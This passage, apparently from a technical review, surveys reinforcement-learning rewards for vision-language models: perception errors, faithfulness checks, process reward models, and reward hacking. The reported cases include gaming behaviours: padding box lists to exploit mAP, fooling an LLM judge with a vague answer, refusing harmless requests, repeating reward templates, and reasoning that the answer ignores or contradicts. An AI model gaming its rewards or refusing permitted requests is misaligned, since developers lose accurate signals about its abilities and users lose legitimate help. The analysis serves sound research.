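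Lin and colleagues caused a similar collapse without a stronger length penalty. They trained a model on stored responses, of which 70% were direct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 30% were reasoning from the Thinking version. Their method gives the reasoning examples extra weight to correct for this imbalance. Without the correction, the share of responses using the reasoning format on three tests fell from 24.1% to 0.13%, and the model's MathVision score fell from 60.6 to 26.0.

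### Errors that length does not repair

Choosing the right reasoning length helps only if the model could answer correctly at some length. Diao and colleagues argue that the main problem is instead that models misread images. They collected Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers from about 790,000 questions and had GPT-4 attribute each to a misreading of the image or to faulty reasoning. Misreadings were more than twice as common. If a model reads 40 as 46 on a chart, neither longer nor shorter reasoning will recover the correct value.

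Chen and colleagues found a similar ratio in their own model. GPT-5.5 classified 1,758 of 3,657 wrong responses as perception failures and 724 as reasoning failures. Perception failures had a median length of 216 tokens, almost the same as correct responses (214), and their errors usually began early in the response. Reasoning failures had a median length of 305 tokens, and their errors began later. In one example, L2T misread the image and did not correct the error when it examined the image again through its codes.

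These labels come from language models, which may struggle to tell a misreading from a faulty inference. Similar lengths don't prove that further checking would be useless, since the model did not try it. GPRO loses accuracy without its slow perception path, which suggests that another look can help when the encoder has captured the detail. Long reasoning also causes some misreadings, such as the brick count that was right until the model continued.

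L2T measures difficulty by pass rate, which can be low because a problem needs more steps or because the model can't read the picture. L2T favours longer successful responses in both cases, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage longer reasoning on questions that are unlikely to benefit from it.

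## Whether the reasoning describes the image truly and uses what it describes

A response of the right length can still describe the image wrongly, or describe it correctly and then give an answer that does not depend on the description. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it avoids either problem, so the word covers two properties. The first is truth, which means that a perceptual claim (a sentence in the reasoning that states what the image shows) matches the image. The second is use, which means that the claim contributes to the answer, so a different claim would have led to a different answer.

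Suppose a picture shows three blue mugs and two white ones, and the question is how many mugs there are.

| | The claim contributes to the answer | The claim does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | The model writes "three blue, two white" and adds them to get 5. | The model writes "three blue, two white" but would have answered 5 whatever it wrote. |
| False claim | The model writes "four blue, one white" and adds them to get 5. | The model writes "two blue, two white" and answers 5 anyway. |

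All four responses are correct and earn the full outcome reward. Researchers can check whether the claims are true by comparing them with the picture, but to find out whether the model uses a claim, they have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

### Checking each claim against the image

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, measured truth with a judge, the vision-language model Claude 4 Sonnet. The judge first writes a description of the image for its own reference. It then splits the reasoning into sentences, labels each one as perception or inference, and checks only the perception sentences against the image. A sentence such as "so there are five in total" is inference, and the judge does not check it. The score is the unfaithful perception rate (UPR), calculated over a whole test:

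UPR = false perception sentences / all perception sentences

Two of the paper's authors tested the judge by annotating 300 responses from ThinkLite-VL-7B, which averaged 5.7 sentences each. One annotator counted an average of 3.2 perception sentences per response and the other 3.4, and both counted an average of 0.6 false ones. The judge's counts had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs for perception sentences but only 0.69 for false ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. For false sentences, the correlation ranged from 0.56 on school science questions to 0.82 on university-level ones.

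Even 0.69 may overstate the agreement. The comparison uses counts per response, so the judge can match the annotators while flagging a different sentence. The intraclass correlation, ICC(3,1), is also not affected by constant differences, so a judge that flagged one more sentence than the annotators in every response would still score 1.

Judging errors also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose the judge flags 70% of false claims and, by mistake, 5% of true ones. If 10% of a model's claims are false, the judge flags 0.7 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 11.5% of all its claims. If 2% are false, the judge flags 6.3%, so a fivefold difference between models looks less than twofold. The judge may also misread the same small or crowded details as the model it checks, and so approve a false claim.

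### Rewriting false claims

Uppaal and colleagues also tried to correct false claims while the model reasons, without further training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for the first sentence that describes the image falsely. The model is told to rewrite that sentence based on the image and has up to three attempts. It then continues from the corrected text, and Claude checks the new sentences in the same way.

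| Model | Test | UPR: before → after | Accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 → 2.3 | 50.7 → 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 → 1.4 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 → 3.1 | 30.7 → 37.3 |

Before the corrections, OpenVLThinker had the highest rate of false claims on MMVP and the highest accuracy, while MM-Eureka had the lowest of both. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but accuracy is a poor substitute for checking the claims. All four had gone through RL, so their rates do not show whether RL made false claims more or less common.

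The detector and the judge are both Claude models, which probably makes the method look better than it is. In a separate test of detectors, Claude 3.7 scored 97.8 out of 100 at finding false sentences, but the correct labels came from Claude 4, so the test would miss any mistakes the two models share. Still, the reduction does not come only from agreement between Claude models, because a detector from another family, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lowered ThinkLite-VL's rate on MMVP almost as far, to 2.1%.

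The gain in accuracy is less certain. With the Qwen detector, accuracy on MMVP fell from 35.0 to 32.0. A detector also gives the model information about the image. If the question is whether a dog faces left or right, a detector that rejects the sentence "the dog faces left" nearly gives away the answer. Some of the improvement with Claude may come from these hints.

Many false claims also remained. The detector triggered a rewrite for 5,532 sentences, and 2,217 of them (40%) still failed after three attempts. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the visual knowledge to describe the details in those sentences correctly.

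### Swapping the crops

Some models look at parts of the image again while they reason. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, both trained with RL, can write the coordinates of a box. A program then crops that region and adds it to the reasoning as new visual tokens. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers depend on these crops.

Liu and colleagues replaced each crop with a different region of the same image that barely overlapped the original, then had the model answer. For comparison, they left the crops alone and had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the written reasoning, such as the wrong colour for a cart. The effect is the accuracy with the change minus the accuracy without it. The questions, from V* Bench and HR-Bench, are about small details in high-resolution images. The last two rows are for a model they trained themselves with a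 reward called SCCM.

| Model | Change | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Mistake in the text | −13.1 | −13.3 | −9.0 |
| | Wrong crop | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Mistake in the text | −8.2 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
| | Wrong crop | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| SCCM model | Mistake in the text | −17.8 | −17.8 | −16.9 |
| | Wrong crop | −3.7 | −0.6 | −1.7 |

For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, none of these average effects of a wrong crop was statistically significant, but all the effects of a mistake in the text were. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual part of their reasoning. Replacing the crops with random noise gave a similar result.

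The comparison between text and crops is not quite fair, though. The inserted mistake points to a specific wrong answer, whereas a crop of empty pavement gives no information about the cart's colour. The model also has the full image, and its text may already name the colour. A crop altered to show a cart of the wrong colour would be closer to the mistake in the text. The experiment shows that the models rarely need the crop, but it doesn't test whether they would ignore one that contradicted their text.

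Differences in accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. If wrong crops make ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers changed. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted changes in both directions. In DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, wrong crops still changed fewer answers than mistakes in the text did.

A separate check tests whether the crops contain the right evidence by having GPT-4o try to answer the question from only the crops and their coordinates. On V* Bench, GPT-4o answered correctly for 41.0% of Pixel-Reasoner's responses that included crops, while Pixel-Reasoner itself answered 87.4% of those questions correctly. For DeepEyes, the figures were 59.4% and 89.0%. DeepEyes' crops covered only 0.7% of the image on average, so they often left out part of what the question was about.

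GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on about 91% of these V* Bench judgments. It was less reliable on questions about the relative position of two objects, where it judged 55.3% of the SCCM model's crops sufficient, compared with 38.2% for the annotators. This may be because a judge choosing between left and right can guess correctly from a crop that doesn't settle the question.

### A reward for sufficient crops

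Liu and colleagues blame the reward used in earlier training, which encouraged models to insert crops without checking what they showed. Their alternative, Sufficient-Component Cause Model (SCCM) learning, adds a term for crops that are small but sufficient:

reward = answer + format + 0.5 × sufficiency × compactness

Sufficiency is 1 if Qwen2.5-VL-72B can answer the question from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Compactness is the average number of visual tokens that crops add per response in the group, divided by the number they add in this response, and is capped at 2. If a response's crops add 100 tokens and the group's average is 150, compactness is 1.5. The response then receives an extra 0.75 if its crops are sufficient, and nothing extra otherwise.

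The compactness factor was essential. Without it, the model learned to "crop" the entire image, usually twice. These crops always included the evidence but did not zoom in on it.

With the full reward, 75.9% of crops on V* Bench were sufficient, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner. Human annotators found a similar improvement, from 43.7% to 71.7%, so the gain was not limited to the judge used in training. Overall accuracy on V* Bench was also higher (91.1 compared with 85.9), but the lead on the two HR-Bench tests was only about one point. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between better crops and higher accuracy across models and tests.

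It is less clear that the model relies more on its crops. A wrong crop lowered its accuracy on V* Bench by 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, but a mistake in the text also lowered its accuracy about twice as much as Pixel-Reasoner's. The training made the crops much more informative, but a wrong crop still had only about a fifth of the effect of a mistake in the text, as it did in Pixel-Reasoner.

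### Misleading text

Zhao, Shah and colleagues also altered text in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (CVPR 2026 workshop), but they tested ordinary models that do not insert crops. They gave five models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, questions about counting and spatial relations. In one condition, a false caption preceded the question, such as "This is an image with five chairs" when there were three. In another, the model's own reasoning began with a false opening, which it had to continue.

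Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. A neutral caption ("This is an image.") made little difference, and a correct one raised accuracy, so the models were responding to what the text claimed. Adding a doubt such as "but I could be wrong" restored some of the accuracy lost to a false caption, but it also reduced the benefit of a correct one. This suggests that the models did not check the caption against the image before deciding whether to trust it.

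Proprietary models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, were less easily misled. But the test with false reasoning was weaker for them, because Zhao and colleagues could only instruct these models to start from the false opening and could not write it into their reasoning.

The researchers also had the five open models skip their reasoning by inserting a short, empty thought before the answer. Across five tests, accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons, fell in 12 by at most 2.3 points, and stayed the same in one. These models apparently don't need their written descriptions to answer most such questions, yet a false description can still mislead them. Whether a model seems to use its descriptions therefore depends partly on whether the experiment removes them or makes them false.

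### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" in a third sense, to mean that the final answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning. In an example from the *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a model wrongly concludes in its reasoning that a room has one curtain, but then selects the correct answer, two.

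Qwen3-32B, which judges consistency, receives only text, so it can't misread the image. It and two other language models all gave the same verdict in 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the test. But a consistent response can still be entirely false, and a model may choose an answer first and then write reasoning to match. A contradiction is more informative than consistency because it shows that the written conclusion did not determine the answer.

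The models that best withstood misleading text also contradicted themselves most often, even on unaltered questions. When the reasoning starts with a false claim, this is partly due to how the test scores consistency. A model can reach the right answer by correcting the claim in writing, which counts as consistent, or by ignoring it, which counts as inconsistent. Many of the correct answers came from ignoring the claim.

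To see how RL affects this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 32,000 spatial and 15,000 counting questions. Accuracy rose, but the reasoning generally became less consistent with the answers, even on unaltered questions. This is expected when the reward ignores the reasoning. Results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

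In Zhao and colleagues' training runs, accuracy on questions with misleading text also rose, but false captions still caused a pronounced drop compared with unaltered questions. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that RL can make models less robust to misleading text. Mixing true and false captions and reasoning openings into the training data nearly eliminated the drop from false captions. It helped less with false openings, and the reasoning still became less consistent.

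Finally, the researchers rewarded correct answers only when the reasoning was consistent with them. This kept answers and reasoning aligned, but it failed when combined with the mixed captions and openings. When the added text is true, a model can earn the full reward by repeating it without looking at the image. The model learned this shortcut and did not learn to tell true text from false.

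## Rewards for single reasoning steps

A model's reasoning can be consistent with its answer and still misdescribe the image. A process reward addresses this by scoring the individual steps of the reasoning. The scores often come from a process reward model (PRM), a separate model that receives the image, the question and a solution split into steps, and rates each step. An outcome reward model instead gives the whole solution a single rating.

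PRMs have two uses. In Best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions and the PRM picks the one with the highest average step score, which leaves the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the step scores enter the reward or the advantage and are used to update the model. A mistaken score affects at most one answer in selection, but in training it can reinforce an error that the PRM scored too highly.

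### Labels from sampled continuations

Training a PRM requires many steps labelled correct or incorrect, and human labels are expensive. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, produced the labels automatically. Models from the InternVL2.5 family wrote four solutions to each question, and a program split each solution into at most 12 steps. For each step, a model received the solution up to that point and completed it 16 times. The step's expected accuracy is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and the step counts as correct if this share is above zero. The resulting dataset has about 400,000 solutions with 2 million steps, and about 10% of the steps are labelled incorrect.

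If 3 of 16 continuations succeed, the step's expected accuracy is 3/16, or 0.1875, and the step is labeled "correct". One step in the dataset has this value. The question asks for the date in a letter, and the step is to look for any reference to a date in the text. That step makes no claim that could be false, so its low value probably reflects how hard the question was for the model. The sentence before it, which only announces the steps, got 1/16. If a harmless step has a true success rate of 1/16, all 16 continuations fail 36% of the time, and the step is then labeled "incorrect".

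Steps that make false visual claims can also be labelled correct. In the earlier example of the five mugs, a step that miscounts the colours as four blue and one white still gives the right total, so all 16 continuations may succeed. A continuation can also succeed by using the image again to correct the claim, or by ignoring the claim. If one success is enough to label a step correct, almost any step would pass on a question with four options, because random guessing succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Guessing would succeed 4 times in 16 on average, more often than the continuations of the step about the letter.

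Stricter thresholds lowered the average score after selection. It fell from 41.1 to 40.5 when Wang and colleagues required an expected accuracy above 0.125, and to 40.0 when they required one above 0.25. These differences are small, but a higher threshold mislabels more harmless steps on hard questions.

The researchers also trained a PRM on the change in expected accuracy from one step to the next, which more closely measures what a step contributes. It reached only 37.4, which they attribute to noise in the labels. With 16 continuations and a true success rate of 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. The difference between two estimates has a standard error of almost 18 points, which can easily hide the effect of a single step.

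### Choosing among eight answers

VisualPRM is a process reward model with 8 billion parameters. When it chose among eight solutions to each question, InternVL2.5-78B's average on seven reasoning tests rose from 46.0 to 51.9. The gains ranged from 0.7 points on MMMU, a test of university-level questions, to 12.1 on DynaMath, a mathematics test. None of this came from reinforcement learning, since InternVL2.5-78B itself was unchanged and wrote eight solutions to each question instead of one.

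Wang and colleagues found that other ways of choosing among solutions also help the smaller InternVL2.5-8B, which averages 32.8 with a single solution. They trained their outcome reward model on nearly the same data as VisualPRM.

| Selection method | 8 solutions | 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 38.8 | 40.9 |
| Outcome reward model | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| VisualPRM | 41.2 | 44.0 |

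A simple vote would have provided 6.0 of the 8.4 points gained with eight solutions. Scoring individual steps added 1.5 points more than scoring whole solutions, and this lead grew to 4.3 points with 128 solutions.

Selection results also depend on the model that writes the solutions, so the same researchers built VisualProcessBench to test directly how well PRMs recognize incorrect steps. Human annotators labelled 26,950 steps in 2,866 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and a PRM has to find every error, not just the first.

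F1 combines precision (the share of steps a PRM assigns to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of steps in that class that it finds). The benchmark score is macro F1, the average of the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for incorrect ones, so a PRM can't score well by approving every step. InternVL2.5-8B, for example, scored 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones. Its macro F1 of 48.0 is below the 50.0 that Wang and colleagues give for random guessing. VisualPRM scored 62.0, about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash with 62.3, so both still misjudge many steps. The labels do not separate misreadings of the image from errors of logic, so readers can't tell from the overall score which kind a PRM misses.

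### A PRM that reasons before it scores

VisualPRM scores steps without writing any reasoning of its own. In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking that first writes an analysis of the whole solution and then gives each step a 0 or a 1. Its labels come from VisualPRM's data. Steps with an expected accuracy of at most 0.125 count as incorrect, and those with at least 0.75 count as correct. Steps in between, such as the one with 3 successes in 16, count as uncertain and are not used as labels in training. The false claim about the mugs would count as correct, since all of its continuations succeed.

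The PRM first learned to imitate analyses written by the language model Kimi-K2.6, then trained on 40,000 solutions with RL, which rewarded it mainly for matching the labels. The finished PRM only selects among other models' answers, so its scores are never used to train an answering model.

On VisualProcessBench, VRPRM scored 69.2, compared with 62.2 for VisualPRM in the same evaluation. Without the written analysis, VRPRM scored 65.5, so the analysis accounts for about half of the lead. The rest may come from the newer base model, the cleaner labels or the training method. The analysis also increased VRPRM's time per solution from 0.6 to 2.1 seconds, while VisualPRM took 0.4 seconds.

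In Best-of-8 selection, VRPRM raised InternVL2.5-8B's average on six tests from 36.9 to 58.7, while VisualPRM raised it to 43.0. This difference is surprisingly large for a PRM that leads by seven points at recognizing errors. It needs independent confirmation, especially because VRPRM's training prompts contained the correct answer. Chen and colleagues state that the model never received the correct answer in testing.

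### Continuations as the reward

The success rate of continuations can also serve as a reward directly, without a PRM. Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessThinker*, did this while training Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos. The model writes its reasoning in marked steps. For each of the first six steps, it then writes four continuations, and the step's score is

c = continuations with the right answer / 4

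The process reward is the average of these scores. A response with a wrong answer can therefore receive some reward for a good beginning, but the program replaces averages below 0.5 with a small penalty. With four responses per question, the method needs up to 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 continuations in addition to the responses.

When step scores are averaged into one reward, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. A bad step may lower the reward of the whole response, but the update does not treat that step differently from the others. The scores are also imprecise. If continuations from a step succeed 50% of the time, an estimate based on four of them has a standard error of 25 percentage points.

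### Lower advantages for false claims

In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply their reward signal to individual tokens. Their PRM, Perceval, checks each claim about the image against the image and returns the exact wording of the false ones. They trained it on Qwen2.5-VL responses in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked the errors. Most of the responses were to questions about finding objects in large pictures.

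During RL, a program locates these passages in the response and changes the advantage A of their tokens to

A′ = A − α · |A|

All other tokens keep A. The researchers set α to 0.1. In the earlier example with two correct answers among five, tokens in a false claim get +1.10 instead of +1.22 if the response is correct, and −0.90 instead of −0.82 if it is wrong.

The false claim in the correct response has a positive advantage, so the update still reinforces it, only a little less strongly. Even setting α to 1, the largest value permitted, would only reduce that advantage to zero. If every response in a group is correct, A is zero and the penalty disappears, however many false claims the responses contain.

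With a larger penalty (α = 0.3), a 3B model scored 78.5 on V* Bench, below the 80.1 it reached with plain GRPO. Min and colleagues suggest that a penalty this large also discourages the harmless words in each marked passage.

Perceval can also correct a model while it answers. A program cuts off the response before the first false claim, and the model continues from there. With up to 16 rounds of correction, the trained 3B model scored 89.5 on V*, compared with 85.9 for a vote among 16 answers.

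*Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) also varies the advantage within a response, but it uses each token's entropy and dependence on the image, so it needs no model to check claims. As with other rewards for using the image, a token can depend on the image even if the model misread it.

### Matching steps to a stored solution

A program can check some steps by itself if it has a worked solution to compare them with. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, take one solution per training problem from VisualPRM's data and keep the steps labelled correct. The model has to end each of its own steps with a short result in a box, such as a length or an expression. Simple rules then compare these results with the stored ones, in order, and no stored result can count twice. The reward is

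0.10 · format + 0.25 · correct + 0.75 · correct · matched · (1 + 0.15 · consistent)

Here "matched" is the share of steps whose result appears in the stored solution. The other terms are 1 or 0, and "consistent" is 1 when the last step's result equals the final answer. A correct, consistent response earns 1.21 if all four of its steps match and 0.57 if only the last one does. A response with a wrong answer earns at most 0.10, even if all its steps match.

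The method therefore produces updates even when every answer in a group is right, whereas an outcome reward would produce none. It can also penalize a valid solution. If seven of eight responses follow the stored solution and the eighth reaches the same answer through different steps, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.6. Li and colleagues acknowledge that valid alternatives may lose credit.

The rules check only the boxed results, so a false description of the image goes undetected if the result matches. The stored steps also take their labels from VisualPRM, which labels a step correct even if only one continuation from it reaches the right answer by luck.

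StructReward raised the average score of Qwen3-VL models on four tests by 3.6 points at 2B, 4.1 at 4B and 4.4 at 8B. It is unknown how much of this gain comes from scoring steps, because the comparison is with the untrained models and the full method also includes supervised training on 5,000 solutions and practice in finding errors. The study has no run with an outcome reward alone. It also doesn't report training times, although the reward should take little compute because it doesn't need a separate model.

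### Comparing responses with a written description

*PaLMR* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) prepares facts about the image instead of a list of results. Before training, Gemini writes a structured description of each image that lists objects and their attributes and positions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attempts each question several times, and the best attempt serves as the reference response.

PaLMR still uses a language model as a judge during RL, but this judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, works from a text description. It judges whether the new response is more faithful to the description than the reference response is. On 100 responses to geometry problems, these comparisons agreed with human annotators more than 88% of the time, more often than the judge's ratings of single responses did.

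The judgment acts as a gate on the usual reward:

reward = visual score · (0.9 · correct + 0.1 · format)

The visual score is 1 if the new response wins the comparison and 0 if it loses, so a correct answer gets no reward when its reasoning loses. Because the score is relative to a reference, a response with one false claim wins if the reference has two, and an accurate response can lose to a better one. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe this as giving no reward to reasoning with perceptual errors.

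### Gains over an outcome reward

Three of these methods allow a fairly direct comparison with outcome-only RL, because the researchers trained the same starting model on the same questions with each kind of reward. The scores are averages over four video tests for ProcessThinker, eight image tests for Perceval and four for PaLMR.

| Method | Starting model | Outcome reward only | With step or claim checks |
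|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessThinker | Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Perceval | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Perceval | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| PaLMR | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| PaLMR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.0 | 61.9 |
| PaLMR | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| PaLMR | Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9 | 69.1 |

All the averages rose, by up to about two points, but some individual scores fell. For example, Perceval's 7B model lost 0.7 points on ChartQA. ProcessThinker reached 59.7 by replacing the outcome reward with the process reward, but only 57.9 with an equal mixture of the two, which is hard to explain if adding step scores simply helps.

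Perceval's reported gain at 3B is probably an overestimate. Min and colleagues compared values of α on four of the eight tests, and their 3B model gained an average of 3.0 points on those four and 0.4 on the others. The 7B model's gain of 1.1 points is a fairer estimate. On V*, which has 191 images, the 3B model gave six more correct answers and the 7B model gave four more.

PaLMR's clearest improvement was on HallusionBench, where the 7B model scored 70.9 instead of 66.7. The improvement disappeared with Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 75.2 with PaLMR and 75.3 without. Li and colleagues attribute this to the references, which came from the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A stronger model beats them almost every time, so the gate stays open and training becomes ordinary GRPO. The references would have to improve along with the model.

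How the visual score entered the reward made less difference. The 7B model averaged 61.4 on the four tests when the researchers added the score as one term of a weighted sum, and 61.6 when they gave a bonus for responses that were both correct and faithful.

These comparisons mostly measure final answers, not whether the claims about the image became truer.

### Extra computation and shared errors

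Methods trained on the same number of questions can use different amounts of computation. VisualPRM's labels required about 32 million continuations, 16 for each of 2 million steps. This computation was done once, before training, and both VRPRM and StructReward reuse the labels. ProcessThinker generates new continuations throughout training, while Perceval and PaLMR run a second model on responses during training. Wu and colleagues name this computation as their method's main limitation. Their table does not show whether outcome-only RL would have matched their method if it had used the same computation to generate more responses. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) lists the resources required as a drawback of process rewards in general, along with models learning to exploit the reward model.

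A PRM may miss the same visual details as the model being trained. Perceval and the model it supervises both start from Qwen2.5-VL at the same size. If the vision encoder blurs the difference between 40 and 46 on a chart, both may read 40 as 46, and the false claim passes. Training on Gemini's annotations can make Perceval check more carefully, but it can't supply a detail that the encoder loses. PaLMR's judge avoids this problem because its facts come from a different model, Gemini. But Gemini's description of the image is general, so it may omit the detail on which the answer depends.

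Shared errors also make progress hard to measure. Min and colleagues report that the proportion of responses flagged by Perceval fell during training and then levelled off, and they interpret the plateau as a sign that the model was not learning to deceive Perceval. This proportion reflects only errors that Perceval can detect. Suppose Perceval detects 70 of every 100 false claims, and training eliminates half of those 70. Flagged claims fall by 50%, but false claims fall by only 35%, and Perceval misses 30 of the 65 that remain.

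## Reward hacking in visual training

Reward hacking is when a model learns to earn more reward without getting better at what its developers wanted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it by comparing two scores for the same response. The measured reward comes from the program used in training. The true reward is what the response would earn if the program could assess everything the developers care about. Under this definition, hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards responses that raise the measured reward but lower the true one.

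*Right in the Right Way* (2026), a paper on writing code, uses a looser definition of reward hacking. The model writes a program and the tests for it. The measured reward comes from running the program on the model's own tests, and the true reward comes from running it on correct tests. The gap between the two counts as hacking, even if the true reward doesn't fall.

The two definitions disagree on some of the behaviour that visual training produces.

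| Behaviour that raises the reward | Effect on the intended skill | True reward falls | Gap opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding boxes for absent objects | Detection gets worse | Yes | Yes |
| Guessing the answer from the question's wording | Reading of images stays the same | No | Yes |
| An answer habit that also works on new tests | Test accuracy rises, reading of images stays the same | No | Only if the purpose was to teach reading of images |

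The third case covers blind gains, such as those that Xiang and colleagues traced to cues in the question text. A developer has reason to call these gains hacking if the goal is for the model to read circuit diagrams, but not if the goal is for it to pass physics exams.

To show reward hacking, researchers have to name the intended skill and measure it separately from the reward. In text tasks, they can sometimes measure it exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an exact verifier scores every response while the model trains against a deliberately weakened one. For most questions about images, no program can check whether the model read the picture, so researchers rely on separate tests or a judge model.

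### Padding a list of boxes

*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to draw bounding boxes around the objects named in a prompt. Each prompt also included one to three descriptions taken from other examples, and the model was supposed to leave out anything absent from the image. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), which is the mean of each category's average precision.

The standard COCO program for computing mAP skips any category that has no true object in the image, so a box for an absent cat doesn't lower the score. Suppose a model boxes two dogs perfectly, and the image also contains a blurred shape that has a 20% chance of being a cat. If there is no cat, mAP is 1 with or without a cat box. If there is one, leaving out the box halves mAP to 0.5. Adding the box raises the expected reward from 0.9 to 1.0 if the box is accurate, and it would still raise the expected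 reward if the chance of a cat were much smaller.

Shen and colleagues corrected this with a reward they call odLength:

reward = mAP × min(1, number of true boxes / number of predicted boxes)

| Response | Expected reward with mAP | Expected reward with odLength |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two dogs and a possible cat | 1.00 | 0.73 |

In this example, the extra box now pays only if the chance of a cat exceeds 40%.

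The researchers trained the same model with each reward and tested it on COCO images, listing all 80 COCO categories in the prompt. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the model detects. OVDEval is a harder detection test that includes logos, landmarks and spatial relations.

| Reward | COCO (mAP) | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
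|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| odLength | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training with plain mAP left the model worse than before, so this case meets even the strict definition. The size of the precision gain is less certain, because the paper's text gives 57.6 and its table gives 67.3.

The problem also showed in output length. Responses grew dramatically during training with the plain scores, especially without the penalty for drifting from the original model, but stayed short with odLength. The long responses contained repeated boxes as well as wrong categories. The repeats probably didn't lower AP, which is the area under the precision-recall curve, because boxes listed after the model has found every object don't reduce that area. In examples from the odLength run, the model identified which objects were present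 before giving coordinates.

The corrected reward has its own bias, towards short lists. In the 32B model, precision rose from 57.3 to 74.0 but recall only from 47.6 to 48.7. The COCO test may understate the harm from this bias, since Shen and colleagues removed categories with more than ten boxes. *Artemis* (2025) penalizes both a wrong number of boxes and missed objects. Wang and colleagues' survey mentions models that exploit a different score, the hit rate, by shrinking a box to a single pixel or stretching it over the whole image.

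Models can also exploit a language model that judges answers in place of the formula. In pilot experiments for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a model trained for more than 500 iterations began to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some judges gave this a high reward. The developers then built separate verifiers for different subjects, and recommend testing each one on the kinds of output it will receive.

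### Refusals, keywords and evidence

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on one task. The model sees an image and a request, and should answer if the request is harmless and refuse if it is risky. The researchers first gave Qwen3-VL models of four sizes supervised training on 2,439 examples, then trained them with GRPO on 649 more. They distinguish three kinds of hacking, which can occur in the same response:

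- **Decision hacking** exploits an imbalance in the reward, for instance by refusing harmless requests.
- **Evidence hacking** mentions things in the image to collect a bonus, without basing the answer on them.
- **Reward-form hacking** repeats a high-scoring template whatever the input.

The simplest reward, R1, depends on whether the request is risky and whether the response contains a refusal phrase. Yao and colleagues call it "outcome-only", although it does not compare the content with a correct answer. R2 adds up to 3 points for words shared with a reference answer. R3 also rewards words from a prepared list of about 19 things visible in each image, and penalizes content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer. R3 checks only the words, so "the knife is on the table" and "the knife is in his hand" can earn the same bonus.

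A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results with four measures:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of responses that the judge classifies as hacking.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counted only where the reward prefers the RL model's response to the supervised model's.
- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the judge's score, from 0 to 10, between the supervised and the RL model.
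- The worse rate is the share of questions on which that score fell.

The table gives the reward hacking rate, in percent, on 320 requests that were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: refusal and form | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| R2: adds reference words | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| R3: adds image words | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

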